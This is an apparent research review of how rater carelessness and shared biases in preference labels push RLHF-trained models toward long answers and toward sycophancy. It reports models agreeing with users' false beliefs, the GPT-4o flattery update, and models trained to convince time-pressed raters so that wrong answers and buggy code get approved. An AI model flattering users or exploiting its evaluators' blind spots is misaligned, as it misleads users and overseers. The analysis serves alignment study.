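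Elhassan and colleagues then tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different groups of features. A model based on what they call surface features fitted slightly better than one based on accuracy and harmlessness (0.588 against 0.551, where 0 means no improvement over guessing). But the surface features include the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. A complete answer is usually better for a patient, so the 0.588 does not measure the effect of length alone. The model with all the features reached only 0.731, far less than the sum of the two, so the groups overlap a great deal.

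In 2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* had already reported that raters were subject to priming, where something they have just seen affects their next judgment, and had examined how quality scores varied with length. The more recent studies add expert raters, and the study of lawyers includes an experiment that changes length directly.

### Whether careless raters lean more on length

Separate studies have found that raters leave the ends of answers unread, that people change some of their choices within days, and that experts' choices correlate with answer length. None of these studies compares how much careful raters and hurried or inconsistent ones rely on length, so they don't show whether rater error is linked to this spurious feature.

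The closest thing to it is *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, which examines a different cue, assertiveness. The researchers carefully checked a subset of answers for errors and compared their results with those of ordinary raters. The ordinary raters missed factual errors, especially when the answer sounded assertive, so the gap between careful and ordinary judgments clearly depended on a feature of the text. However, the raters were looking for errors rather than choosing between answers, and the researchers differed from them in knowledge as well as effort.

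Haste could either strengthen or weaken raters' preference for longer answers. The text that PreferRead's raters skipped was mostly at the ends of answers, where a long answer has its extra material. A skimmer may therefore miss the additional examples that might impress a careful rater. Which effect is stronger depends on whether raters respond more to how long an answer looks or to what it contains.

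A researcher could run a first test on PreferRead's public data by splitting the raters into the half who read more and the half who read less, then comparing how often each half chose the longer answer. With about 3,000 judgments in total, the smallest detectable difference would be about five percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for repeated judgments by the same people.

The split should be based on how much a rater read of the other nine pairs, not of the pair in question. Raters read more of the answer they choose, so choosing the longer answer would itself raise the number of words read for that pair. Even with this measure, people who skim may differ in taste from people who don't.

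An experiment could remove that problem by randomly assigning some raters a strict time limit. As in the work of Yang and colleagues, each comparison could appear once with the better answer longer and once with it shorter. Repeating some items would show whether the time limit also makes raters less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a labeling budget of $5,000.

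Under time pressure, raters might miss more factual errors without choosing the longer answer any more often. Their preference for length would not have changed, but a reward model trained on their votes would give length a larger share of the score. A researcher would therefore have to estimate the weight raters put on correctness as well as the weight they put on length.

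## MultiPref: what can be learned when each rater is identified

Most public preference datasets do not record which rater made each judgment, so nobody can use them to check whether raters who make more mistakes also favor long answers more. MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues presented in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), is one of the few that identify each rater. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair, and each could rate one answer as slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports 10,461 pairs and 227 raters in the public version. Ties make up 26% of the judgments.

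### Disagreement among experts and crowd workers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) count a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this rule, 39% of pairs are disputed in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa is 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.89 that HelpSteer3-Preference reached by discarding outlying ratings.

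Expertise does not seem to make raters agree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts on a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be between a tie and a slight preference, which is less serious than preferring opposite responses. Expert and crowd labels also produced the same rankings of language models. But a ranking averages over many pairs, while a reward model learns from each label separately, so disagreement that doesn't change the ranking can still affect training.

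*Whose Gold?* also compared three language model judges with both groups. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Crowd workers and language models may rely on the same visible cues, or they may just share ordinary tastes that specialists lack.

Three of the *Diverging Preferences* researchers read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes of disagreement.

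| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both answers are reasonable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than error.

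With 50 pairs per dataset, the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of about 13 points. More seriously, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the raters. If a hurried rater picks the necklace essay because it looks thorough and a careful one picks the short reply, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste. The 38% could therefore include both sincere preferences about length and errors that correlate with length.

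Raters also share a preference for longer answers, though they disagree about individual pairs. Ferrara and colleagues examined MultiPref judgments in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Excluding ties, raters chose the longer answer 73% of the time. If each rater independently chose the longer answer with that probability on every such pair, two raters would agree only about 61% of the time, so frequent disagreement is compatible with a strong average preference for length.

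### Reward models on disputed pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair that splits raters evenly should get a margin near zero. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identify disputed pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random disputed pair gets a smaller margin than a random pair on which raters agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. A reward model they trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored 0.46, and one trained on every individual vote scored 0.44. Two large public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40.

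So keeping the minority votes did not make the model less decisive about disputed pairs. This may be because raters often dispute pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher gives those pairs a large margin. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They got better results from a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. It scored 0.62 and matched the ordinary model's 66% accuracy on preferences.

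A developer who knows that raters disagree on a pair can remove it or give them a clearer criterion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports early experiments that linked opposite preferences to reliance on text format. In those experiments, writing down in advance what each preference should depend on helped reward models avoid such cues. This works by preventing conflicts, so it would not help where raters agree on the longer answer for the wrong reason.

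### Gold questions

Companies that collect labels often check raters with gold questions, items with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the 2025 paper on the Community Alignment dataset, describes a typical scheme. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, raters later had to justify 28% of their choices in writing, and the organizers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks. Written reasons can expose copied text, but the experiment with secretly swapped choices suggests that they are weak evidence of how carefully someone chose.

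Preference pairs rarely have a known correct answer to test raters against. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose drawing gold questions from the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, ideally after experts have checked them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared gold questions of this kind with obvious tests such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got all the gold questions right were more accurate on ordinary pairs than raters who missed at least one, and the gap was larger when the gold questions were realistic pairs.

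The worked example shows a problem with choosing gold questions by certainty. Population A's reward model has a margin of 2.20 when the better answer is longer and 0.66 when it is shorter, so the better answer is longer in all of its most certain pairs. Careful raters get 90% of these pairs right, and so do careless raters, who pick the longer answer. An expert who checked the gold answers would find nothing wrong, because they are correct. If the correct answers were the shorter ones instead, careful raters would still get 90% right, but careless raters would get only 10%.

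Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that adding gold questions improves monitoring more slowly than standard statistics would suggest. A rater who earns a bonus for passing has a reason to work just hard enough to pass, and a longer test lets the rater aim closer to the pass mark. In one of their models, a rater who isn't trying picks at random. In population B's terms, this is the harmless kind of carelessness, and a test designed to catch it can miss raters who save effort by choosing responses by length.

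### Filtering and voting in the worked example

A simple way to clean preference data is to have two people judge each pair and keep only the pairs on which they agree. In population A, two random raters agree on 82% of the pairs whose better answer is longer and on 55% of the others. When they agree, they are usually right. Their joint choice is the better answer in

0.90² / (0.90² + 0.10²) = 98.8%

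of the pairs in which it is longer, and in 0.66² / (0.66² + 0.34²) = 79.0% of the pairs in which it is shorter. Squaring both probabilities doubles the log-odds, so both fitted weights double as well.

| Labels from population A | Better answer wins when longer | Better answer wins when shorter | Longer answer wins | Quality weight | Length weight | Length ÷ quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
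| One vote | 90% | 66% | 62% | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Two raters, agreed pairs only | 98.8% | 79.0% | 67.5% | 2.86 | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 73.2% | 62% | 2.28 | 1.27 | 0.56 |

Filtering raises the accuracy of the labels, the usual measure of success, from 78% to 91%. But it doesn't change the weight of length relative to quality, and the longer answer now wins more often. Keeping β at 0.1 would also double the effect of length on the log-odds, raising the advantage of the longer of two equally good answers from a factor of about 2,000 to more than 4 million.

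Filtering changes the pairs as well as the labels. It discards 45% of the pairs whose better answer is the shorter one but only 18% of the rest, so the better answer is the longer one in 60% of the remaining pairs. Length and quality, which were independent, now have a correlation of 0.20. Even a flawless rater who relabeled the filtered data would choose the longer answer more often. In Bombari and Mondelli's analysis of regression, this kind of correlation can shift part of a core feature's weight to a spurious feature. In population B, where errors do not depend on length, filtering discards both kinds of pair at the same rate and the length weight stays at zero.

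Majority voting keeps every pair, so it does not create this correlation. With three votes, accuracy on the conflicting pairs, where the better answer is shorter, rises from 66% to 73%. Accuracy on the other pairs rises too, and the longer answer still wins 62% of the time. More votes eventually help, because careful raters outnumber careless ones. With 15 votes per pair, which few developers would pay for, the majority is right on 90% of the conflicting pairs and the longer answer wins only 55% of all pairs.

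If careless raters cast 60% of the votes instead of 30%, majority voting makes labels less accurate on pairs where length favors the worse response. A single vote on these pairs is right 42% of the time, and a majority of three only 38%. Voting helps on these pairs only if most raters choose correctly, and overall agreement doesn't measure whether they do.

### Estimating each rater's error rate

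When each rater is identified, a developer can give reliable people more weight. The standard method goes back to 1979, when Dawid and Skene, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each label for each possible true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the main assumptions: a rater's behavior is constant, and once we know the true label, one rater's error tells us nothing about another's. The probability of a set of votes is then a simple product,

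P(votes | true label) = P(vote 1 | true label) × P(vote 2 | true label) × …

Neither the true labels nor the raters' error rates are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating each. It can take the majority label as a first guess, estimate how often each rater departs from it, use those rates to recompute the probability of each true label, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. With two possible labels, a rater who is right 90% of the time moves the log-odds by 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time moves them by 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters.

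The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rates, can recover more true labels than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that it recovered 88.7% of labels, against 85.4% for majority vote, in a simulation with three votes per item and no adversarial raters (people who are wrong more often than right). The gap was wider, at 88.1% against 79.4%, in a separate simulation where two of the twelve raters were adversarial and error rates differed between the two true labels.

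*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the model's simplest form, with one error rate per rater, is equivalent to random classification noise. In this form, each rater flips labels at random, at their own rate. Raters who follow length do not fit this description. A careless rater in population A picks the better answer half the time, so two careless raters would agree on 50% of pairs if their errors were independent. They actually agree on 82%, the same rate as two careful raters. A careful rater and a careless one agree on 50%.

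Swapping "better" and "longer" in this example would not change the agreement between any two kinds of rater. The algorithm infers the hidden label that best explains the votes. In population A that label should be quality, because careful raters cast 70% of the votes, and the algorithm would correctly treat careless raters as guessing. If careless raters cast 70% of the votes, it would infer length instead, estimate that they were 90% accurate and treat the careful raters as noise. If everyone went by length, it would estimate 90% accuracy for everyone.

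Datasets usually record whether the first or the second answer is better. It can help to record whether the longer or the shorter one is better instead. A careless rater then votes "longer" 90% of the time whatever the truth, and the full confusion matrix shows that this vote carries no information. This fix depends on length influencing raters equally on every pair. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that a single correction may fail when error rates vary with an item's features, even among items with the same true label. In preference data they almost certainly do, since a rater who skims presumably favors an answer more strongly when it is three times as long than when it is slightly longer.

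Similar problems arise when a company asks one reviewer after another to confirm a label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, model a reviewer who supports a correct label with log-odds w and a wrong one with log-odds −w. If the wrong label favors the longer answer and reviewers share a bias of strength d toward length, the log-odds that a reviewer supports the wrong label become d − w. When d exceeds w, a method that treats the reviews as independent assigns the wrong label a probability that approaches 1 as reviews accumulate.

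If w is 1 and d is 2, reviewers support the wrong label 73% of the time, the same rate at which unbiased reviewers support a correct one. After ten reviews, a method that starts undecided and ignores the bias will typically be about 99% confident in the wrong label. A method that allows for a 30% chance of shared bias never goes above 70% confidence in the long run, however many reviews it collects. Yang and colleagues prove that adding a different kind of check can resolve this uncertainty if its ratio of bias to reliability differs from that of the original reviews. For length bias, that might mean asking someone to verify the facts in each answer instead of asking again which answer is better.

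The difficulty remains when language models are the judges. *VoirDire* (2026) notes that combining several judges can reduce individual noise without eliminating a bias they share, and it measures how scores shift when researchers change one thing in an answer. *CARE* (2026) instead tries to infer shared influences, such as verbosity, from the judges' scores alone, which requires assumptions about their structure.

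### A bias parameter for each rater

Ferrara and colleagues build the bias into the training of the language model. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), requires the developer to declare an attribute, such as being much longer than the other answer. Let δ be 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it, and let θₖ be rater k's bias toward it. Then

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) + θₖδ(A) − r(B) − θₖδ(B)).

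The true reward r is the same for everyone, and θₖ raises or lowers the score that rater k perceives. Replacing r with DPO's ratio of probabilities gives the loss for one vote,

−log σ(u + θₖ[δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)]),

where u is the margin from ordinary DPO. If both answers have the attribute or neither does, the bias term vanishes and the loss is the same as in DPO. It is also the same if every θₖ is zero.

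When exactly one answer has the attribute, the bias term makes the language model learn more from a vote against the rater's bias and less from a vote in line with it, because the method treats a vote against the bias as stronger evidence of quality. The size of the update is proportional to σ(−u − θₖ) if the rater chose the answer with the attribute, and to σ(−u + θₖ) if the rater chose the other one. For example, if a rater has a bias of 1 toward length and the model has no preference yet (u = 0), a vote for the longer answer gets a factor of 0.27 and a vote for the shorter one gets 0.73, whereas DPO gives both 0.5.

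### What the votes can determine

Suppose two raters compare answers that differ only in the attribute. The first prefers the answer with the attribute with log-odds of 1.2, and the second with log-odds of 0.4. Perhaps the attribute is worthless and the raters have biases of 1.2 and 0.4. Or perhaps it deserves a reward of 0.8, and their biases are 0.4 and −0.4. Both explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes would not show which is right. In both, though, the first rater's bias is 0.8 higher than the second's.

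Ferrara and colleagues prove this in general. Adding any constant to the reward of every answer with the attribute, and subtracting it from every rater's bias, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The votes therefore determine the differences between raters' biases but not the average bias. The proof requires that any two raters be linked by pairs they both judged, directly or through a chain of other raters, and that exactly one answer in each of those pairs have the attribute. Random assignment of raters to pairs normally ensures this.

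With the relabeling above, the Dawid-Skene model can estimate a bias toward length from votes alone, but only because it assumes that every pair has one of two true labels and that nothing else about the pair affects the votes. BA-DPO instead lets each answer have its own score. This suits preference data better, since raters err more on close pairs, but without the stricter assumption, votes alone can't distinguish a bias that raters share from quality.

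This also explains why only the bias that raters share can give a language model a consistent preference for long answers. Each θₖ is the average over all raters plus that rater's deviation from it. The average bias depends only on the text, so the model can reproduce it by making long answers more likely. A deviation depends on who voted, and the rater's identity isn't part of the model's input when it writes, so it can't favor long answers for one rater and short ones for another in response to the same prompt. Deviations can still add noise to the labels.

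The loss does not determine whether the bias parameters or the language model absorbs the average, so in practice it depends on which learns faster. Ferrara and colleagues give the bias parameters a separate, much higher learning rate, so these parameters absorb most of the average before the language model can. When the researchers raised the language model's learning rate fourfold in one test with names as the attribute, the share of the bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for one attribute and from 84% to 55% for the other, although the main bias parameter ended at nearly the same value.

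### Planted biases toward names

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method against a known bias by adding signatures to 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. They took the first names from published lists of names that signal gender (woman or man) and race (Black or white). Sixty simulated raters voted on the pairs, with an average bias of about 1 toward women's names and about 1.1 toward Black-coded names. At the start, the language models signed with names from each group about equally often.

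| Model and training | Probability of a woman's name | Probability of a Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before preference training | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias parameter | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before preference training | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias parameter | 0.49 | 0.56 |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of DPO's shift with only one bias parameter per attribute. Adding a deviation for each rater changed the probabilities by about 0.01, but the deviations were useful for describing the raters. The estimated biases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted ones. A third of the raters leaned against Black-coded names on average, and the version with one shared parameter predicted their choices on that attribute no better than chance (50%). Individual parameters raised accuracy to 69%.

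The researchers generated the votes from the same formula that the method fits, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They also show that it depends heavily on declaring the right attributes. When the researchers declared only the gender of the name, the Black-coded names stayed at 0.99, and BA-DPO removed just 28% of the shift toward women's names. A developer who declares length and overlooks a related cue could have the same problem.

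### Length in MultiPref

The researchers removed ties from MultiPref, which left 30,847 votes, and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. DPO lengthened the 0.5B model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the 8B model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the increase.

It is hard to say whether half is the right amount, since some of the added length may be useful. Ferrara and colleagues also measured how well each trained model predicted raters' choices on new pairs. The DPO models did better when one answer was much longer, by 13 percentage points at 0.5B and 9 or 10 at 8B. BA-DPO reduced this difference to between 0 and 2 points at 0.5B and 3 to 5 at 8B. A fixed penalty on length removed more of the extra tokens, but it biased the models toward the shorter answer.

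In a set of runs with the 0.5B model, DPO predicted 64.0% of choices correctly when the answers differed greatly in length and 52.1% when their lengths were similar. After BA-DPO with one shared parameter, the figures were 52.6% and 51.6%. With roughly 1,250 test votes on pairs of similar length, 52.1% is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing, so the small model had apparently learned little from these votes except length. BA-DPO removed most of what it had learned about length but could not teach it to judge quality. The researchers report no loss in judged quality, but in the length experiments they had to measure quality with a reward model whose scores tended to rise with length.

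In MultiPref, knowing who cast each vote also did little to help remove the bias. With a separate parameter for each of the 227 raters and no shared one, BA-DPO removed only 17% of the lengthening. It still removed 16% after the researchers randomly reassigned the votes to raters, which destroyed all information about identity. A single parameter for everyone removed 51% in the same set of runs. Each personal parameter gets updates only from one rater's votes, so the average across raters, which is what affects the chatbot, moves slowly.

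A strong preference in the votes also does not always lead to a large change in a model's answers after training. Raters favored answers with Markdown formatting about as strongly as long ones, with odds of about 2.7 to 1 for each. But DPO raised the share of the 0.5B model's answers that were formatted by only 3.5 percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty in that estimate.

### Whether length deserves some reward

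A longer answer may win because it includes a step the shorter one omits or a useful example. If so, BA-DPO can treat part of a real improvement as bias. The two cases cannot be told apart from the votes because, as the proof shows, raters would make the same choices whether length deserved the reward or they all shared a bias toward it. The disputes in *Diverging Preferences* do not resolve this either, since they show that people differ about length but not what their average preference should be.

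By default, BA-DPO uses the language model's behavior before preference training as the standard and treats any shared lean beyond it as bias. For names, a developer can replace this standard with a target, such as an equal chance of each group, but length has no obvious target. The model's average answer length of 289 tokens before preference training may already include some of the bias, because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the answers that most raters chose, and raters favored long ones.

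Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased, which would fix the average for everyone else. For length, someone would first have to decide what an unbiased rater would choose. An experiment could avoid part of that difficulty by adding words to an answer without adding information. The padded version would be no better, so a preference for it would be a bias. But raters may respond differently when the extra words look like new content, so the result might not apply beyond padding.

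### Comparing careless and careful raters

The differences between raters do not depend on how much length should be rewarded, so MultiPref is well suited to testing whether less reliable raters rely more on length. A researcher could estimate each rater's length bias from pairs that differ greatly in length and compare it with how often that rater disagrees with others on pairs of similar length. The same data would show whether crowd workers favor longer responses more than experts do. Ferrara and colleagues report neither comparison.

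If the work were spread evenly, each rater would have about 80 votes on pairs that differ greatly in length. An estimate of one rater's bias would then have a standard error of at least 0.25, which is too large to judge that rater but small enough to compare groups of raters.

The analysis would need one change to BA-DPO. Someone who clicks at random has log-odds near zero on every pair and would appear to have little bias toward length, just as random flips shrank every weight in the worked example. One of Liu and colleagues' models gives each rater a scale factor that shrinks the effect of quality when the rater makes less effort. Adding this factor to BA-DPO would let the researcher compare how much weight raters put on length relative to quality. A higher ratio among raters who often disagree with others when the two responses are similar in length would be direct evidence that rater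 inconsistency and length bias are correlated.

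## Sycophancy: errors that raters share

Sycophancy is harder for raters to recognize than length, because they have to know that the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise. One answer agrees and describes how the body converts the tissue, and the other explains that this can't happen. A rater who believes the same myth will pick the first answer and consider it accurate, however carefully they read both.

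Many raters can make this error in the same direction. They would then agree with one another, as they do when they share a preference for length, and no one could distinguish their bias from real quality using the votes alone.

A rater may favor an answer because it matches the user's view or because it sounds convincing, and studies of sycophancy often do not separate these two reasons. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and note that current research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers.

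### Matching the user's views

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five chatbots. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To see whether human preferences encouraged sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features.

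The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, a single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers.

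This analysis relies on GPT-4 to judge truthfulness. If GPT-4 missed the same errors as the raters, the regression could not fully separate agreement from accuracy. The feature also covers more than sycophancy. For example, an answer that respects a request for vegetarian recipes matches the user's preferences and is better for it. The raters were also judging answers to their own prompts.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write a deceptive paragraph supporting each one, using a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts. The same language model also wrote a paragraph refuting each misconception. Five independent raters judged each pair without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the refutation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true.

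Because these raters were judging someone else's belief, their errors probably came more from persuasive writing than from a wish to hear agreement. The test was also unusually hard, since few chatbot answers come from a model instructed to deceive.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the deceptive paragraph to the refutation 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it preferred the deceptive paragraph 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare reply such as "That seems wrong to me." The second figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because a preference for longer or more detailed answers would produce the same result.

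Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N selection among a different model's responses made repeating the mistake less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did drop answers. Later training includes imitating example answers as well as preference training, so this comparison alone does not show that preference labels are responsible.

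### From biased labels to a sycophantic model

Shapira and colleagues work out when preference training should make a model more sycophantic. Let p be the probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief before training. Recall that the optimum of reinforcement learning weights each answer by exp(r/β). Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, weighted by how likely the starting model is to write each. Then

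new odds of agreement = p / (1 − p) × m₁ / m₀.

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, even a fairly large ratio barely changes the probability of agreement.

This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that most models with later training give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when the user names an alternative. p is the chance of agreeing after the user has spoken, and a model can give the same answer reliably until someone objects.

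When optimization is weak (β is large), exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. The condition is then simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With unlimited data and votes that fit the Bradley-Terry model, margins equal log-odds, so the gap in average reward is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, and the average covers all such pairs for a given prompt. Weak optimization increases sycophancy if B is positive and reduces it if B is negative. If the votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a slightly positive B is not enough, and Shapira and colleagues prove that it must exceed a bound that depends on the size of the misfit.

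Winning most of the votes does not guarantee a positive B. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat the correction 60% of the time. The tenth contains an absurdity and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of votes overall, but

B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09.

Weak optimization would make agreement slightly less common, mainly by removing the absurd answers. Stronger optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, which here are the plausible ones that agree. At β = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 52.

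In this example, if every pair in the training data sets an agreeing answer against a correcting one, randomly flipping 10% of the labels changes the 60% to 58% and the 1% to 10.8%. B rises to +0.08, so random errors alone reverse the direction of weak optimization. This happens because the flips shrink the extreme log-odds of the absurd answers more than the mild log-odds of the plausible ones. But the reversal matters only for very light training, with β above about 10. At β = 0.1, the flips weaken the increase in sycophancy, reducing the factor from 52 to about 23.

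Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

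The 30% to 40% may include some prompts on which agreement deserved the higher score. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample question asks for the model's favorite color. The researchers also acknowledge that the two sets of instructions could produce different styles, and they did not control for length. The best-of-N test shows that a reward model's preference carries over to answers from another language model, which supports the step from reward to behavior. Neither experiment measured B in human votes, so the step from labels to reward rests on the proof.

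Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. When m₁ is larger than m₀, the penalty is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀),

which is about 0.4 points in the example at β = 0.1. It returns agreement to its level before training, and the researchers prove that no other way of preventing an increase changes the trained model less. It leaves any sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, which is the same knowledge that the raters lacked. Shapira and colleagues did not test it, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

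They also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, as in Anthropic's data. A company could test this by having both the prompt writer and an independent rater label the same pairs.

### Training against raters with little time

Optimization can also make raters less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people could judge a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

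In the first task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, APPS, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions per task and knew the correct answers.

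For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of arguments for this task and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
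|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became more convincing but hardly more correct. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so the raters' errors were biased toward approval. Raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort does not explain the change. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup.

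The programming task provides unusually direct evidence of shared errors. Raters' judgments correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their errors were independent, two raters' judgments would correlate at only about 0.24 (0.49²). The raters evidently shared a standard other than correctness, and their simple tests are a likely source of it. After training, wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, and they were harder to read.

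Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the result. The code for QuALITY cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. A language model trained with these bugs can learn to be persuasive but not to be right.

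When Chandna and colleagues provided the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they made the other changes but kept the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They found a milder version of this flaw in APPS, where about 30% of the programming problems were cut off.

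*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate raters who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable way to study the problem, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the language model. On that point, they respond that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

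The raters' error rates are still valid measurements of how people judged these answers, but they do not show that ordinary preference training has the same effect. The corrected run suggests that a model with access to the evidence can learn to give correct answers instead.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more specific and more cautious. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

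OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It does not attribute the whole problem to that feedback or estimate how much of the shift would have remained without it.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before release, and they seemed to like it. This test could not reveal the problem if these users enjoyed agreement as much as those whose ratings had trained the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

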